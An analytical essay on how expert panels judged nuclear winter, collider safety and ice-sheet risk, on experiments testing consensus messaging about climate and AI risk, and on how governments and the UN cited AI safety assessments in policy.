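In early 1983, the Defense Department asked the US academies to study the atmospheric effects of nuclear war. Their 18-member committee included two scientists who had co-written the nuclear winter paper, a scientist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory and two retired admirals. The committee's chairman wrote in the preface to its report, *The Effects on the Atmosphere of a Major Nuclear Exchange* (National Research Council, 1985), that the committee could not offer a "simple, unqualified finding"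 because much of the basic information did not exist. The committee still concluded that a nuclear winter was a clear possibility. Reviews by Canada's Royal Society and an international committee of scientific unions reached much the same conclusion. Ross (2025) judges in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that the reviews of the 1980s toned down the most extreme predictions of freezing but upheld the general warning.

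That was enough for governments to take the idea seriously. Congress held hearings, and President Reagan called nuclear winter "theoretically possible", according to documents collected by the National Security Archive. But in a 1985 report to Congress, the Defense Department argued that the danger only strengthened the case for the existing policy of preventing nuclear war through deterrence. Sagan had concluded instead that a first strike would be suicidal even if the enemy never fired back. Edward Teller, the best-known physicist at the Livermore weapons laboratory, called Sagan a "propagandizer". Ross notes that Teller did not directly dispute the cooling, but said there was too much uncertainty to know.

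No panel had refuted the warning, but interest in it faded with the Cold War because a large nuclear war had come to seem much less likely. Scouras and colleagues also blame the lack of practical policies, the mixing of science with politics and the difficulty of resolving the uncertainties.

Researchers revived the subject in 2007 with studies of a smaller war between India and Pakistan. Most of the newer studies predict worldwide effects, but a Los Alamos team found that the effects would be negligible. Ross observes that scientists at universities and civilian agencies tend to expect severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories tend to doubt it. He is more critical of the laboratories, whose budgets depend on nuclear weapons, but accepts that neither side has been politically neutral.

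Congress then asked for a new review, which the National Academies published as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The committee set out four scenarios, from a single detonation to an exchange of 2,000 warheads, but did no modelling of its own and did not say how much cooling any of them would cause. It rated knowledge of the climate system as relatively robust but was much less sure about how the war would be fought, how cities would burn and how people would respond. It wanted teams with different models to run the same scenarios and compare results, as climate scientists do.

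Forty years after the first review, experts were still arguing about what would burn and how high the smoke would go. Governments could probably have reduced some of this uncertainty by paying for steady research in between. The committee was reluctant to choose among the existing studies, so an official who wanted to know whether to believe the university scientists or the weapons laboratories would not have found out.

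The UN General Assembly set up its own panel on the effects of nuclear war in December 2024. According to UNA-UK, a group that campaigns for the UN, 144 countries supported the resolution, including China, while Britain, France and Russia voted against it. *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, a page from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, says the panel's brief includes climate, farming, public health and the effects of radiation. The academies' 2025 study did not cover radiation effects. The panel has 21 experts. It consulted governments and outside groups in New York in April 2026 and met in Geneva that September, and its report is due in 2027.

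The Japan Times has already quoted one of its deputy chairs, a doctor who survived the Nagasaki bomb, as hoping to demonstrate through science that a nuclear war "would annihilate the human race". The US academies found nothing close to that. He has every reason to care about the answer, but anyone who wants to dismiss the report in 2027 will quote him.

### Particle colliders

Before the Large Hadron Collider opened near Geneva in 2008, some people feared that it could destroy the Earth. They thought colliding particles might create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the planet, or a "strangelet", a hypothetical speck of matter that would convert everything it touched into more of itself. CERN, the laboratory that built the collider, commissioned a safety review from five physicists, four of them on its own staff.

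*Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) based its safety case mainly on cosmic rays, which strike the Earth with more energy than the collider can produce. The review calculated that cosmic rays had repeated the collider's whole programme about 100,000 times over the planet's history without destroying it.

The cosmic-ray argument has a gap, because anything a cosmic ray creates flies on at great speed and might pass straight through the Earth, whereas some of the collider's products would be slow enough to stay. Ellis and colleagues therefore gave a series of arguments, each covering the case where the one before it failed. Black holes as small as those a collider might make should evaporate at once. If the theory of evaporation was wrong, they would probably keep their electric charge, because losing it depends on similar physics. The Earth and the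 Sun would then have stopped the charged black holes that cosmic rays made, and billions would have built up inside them without any visible effect. If the black holes were both stable and neutral, very dense stars would have trapped them and been destroyed long ago, but astronomers can still see those stars. The review concluded that black holes and strangelets presented "no conceivable danger".

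*The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal critique, complains that an earlier CERN review relied on evaporation, while the new one relied on cosmic rays but was presented as a continuation. Ellis and colleagues kept evaporation as their first argument in the new review, so they added to the earlier case more than they replaced it. Still, it is fair to be uneasy when the main argument for a conclusion changes and the conclusion does not. CERN's scientific policy committee is more open to criticism, because it called the review "proof".

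Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explained what is wrong with that word. A report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion gives the chance only if its argument is sound, and the argument might contain a mistake. Let X stand for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The report's own figure, here one in a billion (10⁻⁹), is P(X|A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound. Suppose the chance that the argument is flawed, P(not A), is one in a thousand, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed, P(X|not A), is also one in a thousand. Multiplying these two chances gives one in a million (10⁻⁶), while the case where the argument is sound adds only about one in a billion. The total is therefore about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly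 all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

One in a thousand is a fair or even lenient estimate of how often scientists make mistakes. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model which suggests that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if they all checked them as closely as the best journals do, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong in about 1% to 2% of cases, even when lives are at stake. In 1954, American weapons designers expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had ignored the contribution of one form of lithium.

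A safety argument can be flawed without the danger being real, as happened with an earlier American collider. One argument that helped justify it rested on the survival of the planets and stars we can see. In 2005, five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that nobody would be around to observe a planet that had not survived, so survival is weaker evidence than it looks. When they corrected the argument, the upper limit on the risk came out even lower than before, at less than one in a trillion per year.

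The formula depends heavily on P(X|not A), the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed, which nobody knows how to estimate. If that chance were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total in the example would be two in a billion, only twice the report's figure. Ord and colleagues accept that this term is the hardest to estimate, and instead ask what it would have to be for the risk to be acceptable. If society would tolerate an expected 1,000 deaths from the collider, and there is a one in 10,000 chance that the safety case contains a serious flaw, then the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They thought CERN would need a substantial argument for a number that low and hadn't given one.

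Many physicists would probably answer that it is far lower, since a mistake in an argument about black holes does not cause black holes to form. That seems right, but it is a separate argument that could also be wrong. The formula most undermines extremely small estimates. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, one of CERN's five reviewers, spoke at a conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, which is smaller than the chance of making a mistake when copying an equation.

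Ord and colleagues also considered the objection that extra uncertainty could lower an estimate as easily as raise it. That is true of most estimates, but a figure close to zero has almost no room below it, so doubt can only raise it. For the same reason, the correction hardly changes a 10% estimate. In the debate about AI, it therefore affects LeCun's near-zero estimate much more than the survey medians, and it would also lower Yampolskiy's 99%.

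"Probing the Improbable" recommends making several independent arguments for the same conclusion, and having a "red team" try to show the danger is real while another team assesses it. If three arguments each have a one in 100 chance of failing, and they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is one in a million. For this reason, the use of several arguments was the best part of CERN's review, although they rely on much of the same physics and are not fully independent.

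The collider has since run for years without harm. People who feared it never gained much standing among physicists, partly because of the review. The point about flawed arguments has lasted better than the fear that prompted it, and both lawyers and philosophers have taken it up.

### Ice sheets and the "least drama" charge

The glaciologist John Mercer warned in 1978 that greenhouse warming could destroy the West Antarctic ice sheet and raise the sea by about five metres. The ice rests on rock below sea level, so warm water can melt it from underneath. By the time the IPCC finished its 2007 report, satellites had shown glaciers in Greenland and Antarctica speeding up, but no model could predict how far the acceleration would go.

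In 2007 the IPCC projected that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. It noted that the range left out future rapid changes in ice flow, because the published literature gave no basis for a number, and warned that larger rises were possible. The exclusion was honest and clearly labelled, but many readers would have seen only the range. The equivalent range in 2001 had gone up to 88 centimetres, so the danger seemed to have shrunk, mostly because the IPCC had changed what it counted. The climate scientist James Hansen complained in 2007 of "scientific reticence" about sea level.

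For *Ice Sheet Contributions to Future Sea-Level Rise from Structured Expert Judgment* (2019), Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues asked 22 specialists to estimate the ice sheets' contribution in ranges instead of single figures. They gave more weight to specialists who had done well on test questions with known answers. For a world 5°C warmer, the combined median was 51 centimetres of sea-level rise from the ice sheets by 2100, with a 5% chance of more than 178 centimetres. The upper estimate for total sea-level rise, which also counted the expansion of warmer water and the melting of smaller glaciers, exceeded two metres.

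In 2021 the IPCC's summary gave a "likely" range for sea-level rise that reached about one metre by 2100 under very high emissions. Drawing partly on the 2019 elicitation, the IPCC added, with low confidence, that a rise approaching two metres could not be ruled out. Engineers designing flood barriers could now find the worst case in a text that governments had approved, clearly distinguished from the expected rise.

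Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate Change Prediction*, argued that climate scientists err "on the side of least drama", and used sea level as a main example. Sea level rose by about 3.3 millimetres a year from 1993 to 2006, while the central projection in the 2001 report was below 2. They attributed this caution mainly to scientists' own values rather than political pressure. Scientists value restraint and distrust emotion, they argued, so they hold dramatic results to a higher standard of proof. Scientists who overstate a danger also tend to suffer more for it than those who understate it.

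The charge of excessive caution fits assessments of the ice sheets well, but those of other subjects less well. Hausfather and colleagues found that the IPCC's 1990 temperature projection held up, and the 2035 date for the disappearance of the Himalayan glaciers was far too alarming. Rasmussen's summary was too reassuring, but its sponsors wanted to promote nuclear power, which is a different fault from scientific caution. Reviewers in the 1980s moderated the predictions of nuclear winter, and nobody knows whether they were right to do so. Caution has also helped panels avoid some mistakes. In 2016 two researchers published a model in which Antarctica alone could raise sea level by more than a metre by 2100, and five years later a revised version gave a much lower figure for this century.

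Assessments seem most likely to understate a danger when it depends on a process that nobody can model yet. Panels leave the danger out of their range of estimates, and readers assume it adds nothing. Panels can largely prevent this by reporting the danger next to the main range with its own confidence rating, as the 2021 assessment did.

### What lasted, and what happened to the warnings

| Warning | Effect of the panels on its standing | What happened afterwards |
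|---|---|---|
| Reactor meltdown | Rasmussen's study was meant to lower it; Lewis and colleagues gave the critics' doubts official support | Three Mile Island raised it further |
| Nuclear winter | Reviews in the mid-1980s raised it | Attention faded after the Cold War; the 2025 review left the size of the effect open |
| Collider disaster | Ellis and colleagues kept it low | The collider ran without harm |
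| Ice-sheet collapse | The 2007 range made it easy to overlook; the 2021 summary raised it | Planners have an official high-end case to work with |

Critics did the least damage to methods whose steps others could check. Fault trees remained in use longer than the risk estimate they had produced because engineers could check one branch at a time and fix any problems they found. The academies' 2025 committee divided nuclear winter into steps for much the same reason. A single risk total with narrow error margins lost credibility, especially when officials compared it with the chance of being hit by a meteor.

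Panels made a warning more credible when they confirmed that the mechanism was plausible, even if they could not say how likely the outcome was. The 1985 committee could not estimate the probability of nuclear winter, yet Congress and the Pentagon had to respond to the warning. Physicists at the time broadly agreed that enough smoke high in the atmosphere would cool the ground, but they disagreed about how much smoke would get there. An AI panel would find it harder to confirm plausibility because AI researchers still disagree about the mechanism.

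A panel's membership also affected its credibility. The 1985 committee included both people who had made the claim it was judging and people from the weapons establishment, so its verdict was hard to dismiss as the work of one camp. CERN's reviewers were probably right, but four of the five worked for the laboratory whose machine they declared safe, and critics could keep pointing this out even if the physics was sound.

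In two of the four cases, events outside the panels' control mattered at least as much as their reports. An accident helped the critics of nuclear power more than the Lewis review could have alone, and nuclear winter dropped off the agenda when the Cold War ended, although the physics had not changed.

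## Experiments on whether expert consensus changes public opinion

It is hard to tell from history how much a panel's verdict changes public opinion, because other events, such as a reactor accident and the end of the Cold War, could also have changed it. Experiments avoid this problem. Researchers tell a randomly chosen group how many scientists agree on something, which they call consensus messaging, and compare that group's opinions with those of a group told nothing about it. Most of the evidence concerns climate change, where about 97% of climate scientists agree that people are warming the planet. Surveys of AI researchers have found far less agreement about catastrophe, so only some of the results apply to AI.

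### How a number might change a policy preference

van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015), in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*, proposed what they call the gateway belief model. People who can't judge climate science for themselves use expert agreement as a shortcut. Someone reads that 97% of climate scientists agree and raises their own estimate of the agreement, which averaged 67% among the Americans in the study. They then become a little more convinced that the climate is changing and that people are the cause. This makes them worry more, and the worry and the new beliefs together make them keener on action. The sentence about 97% contains nothing about policy, so the effect should shrink at each step.

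To test the model, van der Linden's team asked 1,104 Americans the same questions at the start and end of a survey. In between, most of them saw some version of the message, such as a plain sentence, a pie chart or a metaphor. Compared with a control group, they raised their estimate of scientific agreement by 12.8 points. All the answers were on scales from 0 to 100, so one can follow this number through the model. Each extra point of perceived agreement went with 0.12 points more belief that the climate is changing, 0.15 points more belief that people are the cause and, counting the knock-on effects of both beliefs, about 0.10 points more worry. A point of either belief added 0.08 points of support for action, and a point of worry added 0.19. The effect on support of one point of perceived agreement is therefore:

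0.12 × 0.08 + 0.15 × 0.08 + 0.10 × 0.19 ≈ 0.04

Multiplying that by 12.8 gives about half a point on a 100-point scale. Average support was already 75, which left limited room for it to rise, but half a point is still a very small increase for a gateway belief to produce.

### Where the effect shrinks

van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach (2019), in *The gateway belief model*, repeated the test with 6,301 Americans, half of them in a control group. To hide the purpose, they mixed the climate questions with others about drunk driving and the Apple Watch, and told participants that they would see a statement picked at random from a large database. In fact everyone in the message group saw the sentence about 97%, while the control group sorted words. The message group raised its estimate of scientific agreement by 16.8 percentage points and the control group by 0.6. Support for action, on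 a scale from 1 to 7, rose by 0.11 in the message group and 0.03 in the control group.

Nearly all such experiments had taken place in rich Western countries, mostly the United States. Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) therefore recruited 10,527 people in countries from Argentina to Türkiye for *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*. Participants were online volunteers and two-thirds had degrees, so they don't represent their countries, but random assignment still makes the comparison between groups fair. *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (van Stekelenburg and colleagues, 2022) pooled 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination.

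The table gives the results as standardised effects. An effect of 1 means the groups' averages differ by one standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary.

| | Perceived agreement | Belief | Worry | Support for action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| van der Linden and colleagues, 2019 | 0.88 | 0.14 to 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Većkalov and colleagues, 2024 | 0.47 | 0.06 to 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
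| van Stekelenburg and colleagues, 2022 | 0.55 | 0.12 | not pooled | not pooled |

With an effect size of 0.88, a randomly chosen reader of the message would show a larger change than a randomly chosen member of the control group about 73% of the time. That figure falls to between 52% and 53% with an effect size of 0.09, and to just over 50% with 0.02.

Većkalov and colleagues found weak evidence against any direct effect on support for action. *A meta-analytic structural equation analysis of the Gateway Belief Model* (2025), which van der Linden co-wrote, combined nine studies with 12,975 participants and found that the message significantly increased support at the end of the model's chain of beliefs and worry. These results are compatible because a message can raise support slightly through the earlier steps without having a detectable direct effect. With enough participants, an effect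 can also be statistically significant but much too small for a politician to notice.

For an AI panel, the first column, perceived agreement, may matter more than the last, because it is a closer measure of a claim's standing than belief or worry. People in these experiments readily changed their beliefs about what scientists think but hardly changed their own views. This suggests that, if the experts agree, a panel could raise a claim's standing more than the number of people who believe it.

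### The argument over the model

In *The “Gateway Belief” illusion*, Kahan (2017) reanalysed the 2015 data and argued that people who saw the message did not differ significantly from the control group in their beliefs about climate change or their support for action. He thought a badly specified statistical model had obscured this. The 2015 paper's table of before-and-after changes can't be used to check his claim, because it covers the whole sample, including people who never saw the message.

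In *Gateway illusion or cultural cognition confusion?*, van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach replied that the message had changed key beliefs directly and, as they had predicted, affected support indirectly through those beliefs. Their 2019 experiment is a better reply because it had nearly six times as many people and every difference from the control group was significant, including the one in support. Kahan's doubt about whether such differences matter in practice still stands, since an increase of 0.08 on a seven-point scale is small.

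Another weakness, which more participants won't fix, is that experimenters can randomly assign who sees the message but not who becomes more worried. Their evidence that worry increases support is that the two rise together in the same people. Measuring changes instead of levels makes that inference safer, as the 2019 paper argues. But participants who guess what the researchers want may raise all their answers a little, which would make the later steps of the model look stronger than they are. *Strong correlational but no causal evidence* reports a similar problem in research on vaccines. A consensus message raised perceived agreement by about 10 points, and people who perceived more agreement also supported vaccination more, but the experiments gave no evidence that perceiving more agreement caused the greater support.

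Some researchers feared that consensus messages would backfire because people resent pressure to believe something, a response psychologists call reactance. Rode (2022) discusses an earlier study in which a message lowered support for climate policy by provoking this resentment, but points out that the message's total effect was unknown. The large experiments show little sign of a backlash. In 2019, American conservatives raised their estimates of scientific agreement more than liberals did, and in the 27-country study, people who distrusted climate scientists changed their estimates more than people who trusted them. Both groups had more room to raise their estimates because they started lower.

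Outside the laboratory, people also hear claims that dispute the consensus. In *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change*, the consensus message lost most of its effect when participants also saw a petition denying the consensus. *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* cites experiments in which news reports that gave sceptics disproportionate space lowered perceived agreement among scientists. In *The gateway (mis)belief model*, Logemann, Rode and colleagues (2025) found that misinformation lowered perceived consensus and the beliefs that follow from it in the model, and slightly reduced support for action. Climate scientists can answer that the petition's signatories mostly come from outside the field. On AI, a journalist looking for an opposing view can quote a Turing Award winner, whose opinion nobody could call misinformation.

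### When the experts really are divided

A little dissent may weaken a message of scientific consensus. In 2014 the political scientists Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen published a survey experiment on Americans' views of environmental policy, in which even a small sceptical minority of scientists reduced support for regulation.

The 27-country study provides weak evidence of the same thing. A third group read the 97% sentence and also learned that 88% of the climate scientists in a survey of IPCC authors considered climate change a crisis. The extra sentence did not increase people's belief in a crisis, their worry or their support for action. Participants had already guessed about 84% on average, so they may have learned little from it. Većkalov and colleagues also suggest that 88% may be too low to convince people. If so, an AI panel would struggle to convince the public about catastrophic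 risk, because it would have to report much more disagreement among experts.

In a 2020 review of the experiments, Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice separated disagreement among experts from other kinds of uncertainty, including gaps in knowledge and technical uncertainty, such as the error range around an estimate. Disagreement had the most consistent negative effects, while error ranges had no effect or a positive one. In later pooled results, however, both disagreement and error ranges made attitudes slightly less favourable, by 0.12 to 0.15 standard deviations, though neither made the message less credible. Admitting that scientists don't yet know something made the message slightly more credible.

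In five experiments in 2020, including one on the BBC News website, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues gave readers a statistic with or without a numerical range showing its uncertainty. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and in its source barely fell. A vague verbal caveat reduced trust more than a range did.

This is awkward for the two AI assessment bodies, which usually report the split over loss of control by writing that some experts think one thing and others another. That wording tells readers that experts disagree, but without the precision that seems to protect trust. Leaving out the disagreement would probably make a report more persuasive, at least until a sceptic pointed out the omission, but a body whose mandate is to report what the research supports can't do that. It can say what the experts disagree about and, where someone has counted, how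 many are on each side.

### Misreading "very unlikely"

David Budescu and colleagues gave members of the public sentences from IPCC reports and asked what probability the words conveyed. Readers gave less extreme probabilities than the IPCC intended. They took "very likely", which the IPCC defines as at least 90%, to mean a good deal less, and "very unlikely", which it defines as at most 10%, to mean a good deal more. Budescu's team found the same pattern in 24 countries in a 2014 study. When the researchers printed the numerical range beside each term, readers came closer to the official meanings and distinguished better between terms.

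The distortion matters most for claims about rare disasters. If a panel called human extinction from AI "very unlikely" and gave no number, many readers would probably imagine a higher risk than the panel meant. Printing "0–10%" beside the phrase would correct them, though it might also alarm some readers, because a 10% chance of extinction is very high.

Numbers also help to describe agreement when they are high. Myers, Maibach and colleagues (2015) found in *Simple Messages Help Set the Record Straight about Scientific Agreement* that people gave higher estimates of climate scientists' agreement after reading a number than after reading a description in words. Campaigners with a figure of 97% therefore have a clear reason to print it, but the choice is harder for those whose best figure is a median extinction estimate of 5%.

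### Experiments on AI

Consensus messages about climate change work by correcting the public's underestimate of how much experts agree. On AI, the public may instead overestimate how worried experts are. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) compared how 119 academic AI experts and 1,100 members of the public rated 71 possible developments in AI. The experts' average risk rating was 19.3%, and the public's was 34.7%. Most of those developments were not catastrophes, and academics who work on AI may be biased in its favor. But if the same gap exists for catastrophic risk, an accurate account of expert opinion would make many people less worried.

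*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal poll by AI Impacts. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven arguments, and estimated it again. Ten of the arguments were for taking the danger seriously, and the other was a decoy that said only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. Across the main round, 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and the rest didn't change them. The argument from expert opinion came last, below the decoy. A commenter suggested this was because the argument implied that experts put the risk at about 5%, whereas participants had started with an average of 24% and a median of 11%. Anyone above 5% who took the experts seriously had reason to lower their estimate.

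This explanation fits the climate research well, but the poll is weak evidence. With eleven arguments and 500 people, only about 45 would have read each argument, and participants rated the music argument the third most compelling. In an earlier, smaller round, AI Impacts printed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. When it removed the counterarguments, estimates rose on average. These results are more troubling for people who hope a balanced report will raise concern, because an assessment body has to include the counterarguments.

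UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes a larger and more careful experiment by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, in which forecasts attributed to experts had little effect. In March 2024, they divided 2,440 Americans into four groups. They told three of the groups that experts expected AI able to replace workers in many professions to arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave the fourth no date. People who read any of the forecasts became modestly more worried about unemployment, but their support for retraining or a basic income did not noticeably increase. The university's account says in one passage that the shorter timelines worried people most, but in another that only the 2060 forecast had a significant effect, perhaps because it seemed more believable. The forecasts were about jobs, and Menon and Zhang did not vary how many experts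 agreed.

Other experiments tested warnings about AI without isolating the effect of experts. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three, with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw either no headlines or five headlines about AI's existential threat, its immediate harms or its benefits. The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about bias, misinformation and lost jobs, which worried people more than catastrophe throughout. This is evidence against the complaint that official attention to catastrophe must distract the public from present harms, but the experiments did not test whether it distracts governments.

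Tone also seems to matter. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, Johanna's summary of an Oxford master's dissertation, describes an experiment in which 1,200 Americans read a frightening article about AI risk, a hopeful one, a mixture of the two, or nothing. Nine percent of those who read the frightening article called the existential risk extremely high, compared with 2% of those who read nothing. But readers found the frightening article less credible, and all three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI by similar amounts. The experiment used only one article for each tone, so other differences between the texts could explain part of this. These results suggest that the restrained style of assessment bodies need not reduce support for regulation.

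Who delivers the message probably matters too. ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts* reports surveys from 2023 to 2025 that found Americans trusted AI scientists less than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they thought AI research was having dangerous unintended consequences. A person who distrusts AI scientists for that reason might still believe their warnings of danger, as one might believe a tobacco company that admitted smoking was harmful. *Data for Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes an experiment that could help settle this. In April 2026, 635 Chinese adults saw a mock social media post about an AI risk, attributed to scientists, a government, an AI company, traditional media, a science influencer or an AI system. The public dataset does not report results.

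Nobody appears to have published an experiment that tests the effect of a finding by a named AI panel.

### A true message with no 97% in it

Groups that want public pressure for AI regulation have looked for messages that work, and those they have found are mostly about subjects other than existential risk. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports tests with 1,063 people, in which messages about jobs and children did best and messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. These results are useful for a campaign about jobs or children, but they don't help someone whose question is whether AI might escape human control, because making the public care about employment doesn't make that claim more credible.

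Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* cites an earlier poll of Americans in which 59% agreed with the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Many of those who disagreed said that other problems deserved priority. A smaller share of them, 23.4%, rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction. People can apparently agree that the danger is a priority without acting on it, which is roughly what we would expect from the climate experiments.

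"AI researchers put the chance of extinction at 5%" is short and includes a number, but it leaves out the very wide spread of answers to a 2023 survey, and it may lower worry among people who had guessed higher. "Most AI experts think researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" sounds more like the climate message. Field found that more than three-quarters of his sample held this view, but the sample was too small for a careful panel to generalise from it to all AI experts.

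Two findings would better support a short message. In Grace's survey, 70% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, and the UN Panel found that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking. A panel could report both the disagreement about risk and the agreement about missing safeguards: "Experts disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is. Our members broadly agree that nobody yet has a reliable way to keep highly autonomous AI under control." The Panel could defend both sentences from its own reports, and the second makes clear that the disagreement doesn't cover the whole subject. A sceptic could accept this message and remain sceptical, so it would be unlikely to change many people's estimates of the danger, but it might persuade them that it is reasonable for experts to be concerned.

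### The missing experiment

Testing that guess would take five groups. The first would read about something unrelated. The second would read the sentence about missing safeguards, attributed to "AI researchers", and the third would read the same sentence attributed to the UN Panel, with a line explaining what the panel is. The fourth would also read that experts disagree about the likelihood of catastrophe. The fifth would read all of this plus the survey figures and their spread.

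The difference between the second and third groups would measure the effect of naming the panel, which no existing study can show. The fourth group would show how much less persuasive the message becomes when it admits disagreement, and the fifth whether adding numbers reduces or increases that loss. Researchers should ask everyone beforehand what they think experts believe, because the same figure could raise one person's estimate and lower another's. Afterwards they should ask about belief, worry and support for specific measures, such as compulsory incident reports. They should also ask whether participants think competent people take the concern seriously, since the concern could gain respectability in a way that a study measuring only belief would miss.

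The climate results indicate how many people such an experiment would need. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size *d* between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about 15.7/*d*² people. For an effect of 0.1, that is roughly 1,600 per group, or 8,000 across five groups, which is fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited. For an effect of 0.05, the total is about 31,000. A follow-up a month later would show whether any effect lasted.

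A second version should add a rebuttal from a prominent sceptic to each of the AI messages, because few people will read a panel's finding without one. A third should recruit legislators' staff and civil servants, who are the panels' intended readers. There are too few of them to detect effects as small as those on the public, but a few hundred would be enough to show whether a panel's name makes a large difference to how seriously they take a warning.

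## How governments, companies and the press have used the AI reports

No experiment has tested how an AI panel's name affects the officials who read its findings, but officials, executives and editors have reacted publicly to the two bodies since 2024. A minister who mentions a report may only be polite, but citing it as a reason for a policy is better evidence of the report's standing, because the minister expects colleagues to accept that reason. The best evidence would be a decision that a government would not have made without the report, but there are few possible examples.

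### Which governments back the International AI Safety Report

Journalists often describe Bengio's series as backed by about 30 countries. This means that each government nominated someone to the advisory panel. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says these advisers gave only technical feedback and endorsed no policy, so a nomination commits a government to little. But governments as different as those of China, India, Israel and Kenya nominated advisers for a document with a section on loss of control, and a government that thought the idea absurd could have declined.

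The United States backed the 2025 edition but not the 2026 one, although Bengio said American officials had commented on its drafts. They gave no public reason for withholding support. The United States had just left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement, so the decision may reflect a general retreat from international bodies rather than an objection to the findings.

Officials from other countries discussed the 2026 edition at the Delhi summit that February. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026) records the session, in which Singapore's minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, compared her country's position to its role in aviation. Singapore makes no aircraft, but it runs a busy airport and needs the planes to be safe. She wanted governments to turn safety research into workable rules and warned that badly targeted rules would give citizens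 a false promise of protection.

Teo's main example was a law Singapore had passed the year before, which requires online services to remove harmful AI-generated images once someone notifies them. She did not present the law as a result of the report, and it deals with a harm nobody disputes. Teo took the subject seriously, but her mention of the report was not a decision about loss of control.

Bengio and Alondra Nelson, a senior adviser to the report, said in the same session that something was missing between the evidence and legislation. Bengio suggested that scientists could set out possible policies and their likely consequences without choosing one. The report currently makes no recommendations. Including policy options would make its influence easier to trace, since anyone could check which ones a government had adopted.

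### Laws and codes

The EU has gone furthest in legally requiring AI developers to address loss of control. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes the European Commission as saying that these include "risks related to loss of control over the model". Companies can show that they comply by signing the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025). Signatories agree to manage these risks with methods that are at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule the risks out.

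This decision has consequences for companies, but Bengio's reports did not prompt it. The European Parliament approved the Act in March 2024, two months before the interim edition came out, and its preamble already mentioned "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The reports could have influenced the details of the code, which came later. But Bengio also chaired the group that drafted the code's technical measures, and one of his vice-chairs, Daniel Privitera, was a lead writer of the January 2025 edition. Any resemblance between the code and the report may be due to some of the same people working on both.

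The link between the reports and legislation is clearer in California. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on advanced AI and asked a group of experts for advice. Their 2025 report on frontier AI policy cites the January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report among its evidence on risk. In September 2025, Newsom signed a law that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers a model that evades its developer's control. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, said he had drawn on the experts' report.

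Here a citation did contribute to the case for a statute. But Wiener had introduced the vetoed bill in February 2024, before any edition of the report existed, so he did not need it to persuade him. It may have helped him more with colleagues who had thought the first bill speculative. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the three leaders of the expert group, had joined Suleyman in signing the 2023 proposal for an AI panel and was already convinced that such assessments were useful.

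### From Geneva to the Security Council

When the UN Panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres cited it as a reason to act. "We can no longer say we did not know," he said, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). He told governments, "Do not wait."

Guterres concluded from the report that unless countries agree on common rules, the public and its governments will lose influence over where AI leads. This is a political argument about who decides, and he could have made it without the panel. He had also promoted the panel from the start, so his praise is weaker evidence of its standing than praise from a government that had doubted it.

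The panel's findings then went to the Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, as UN News' *'The science is here'* had announced. This is weak evidence that the findings influenced governments, because the General Assembly had arranged for them to be presented there in August 2025, before anyone knew who would sit on the panel or what they would find. Stronger evidence would be a government that changed its position after Geneva and gave the findings as its reason.

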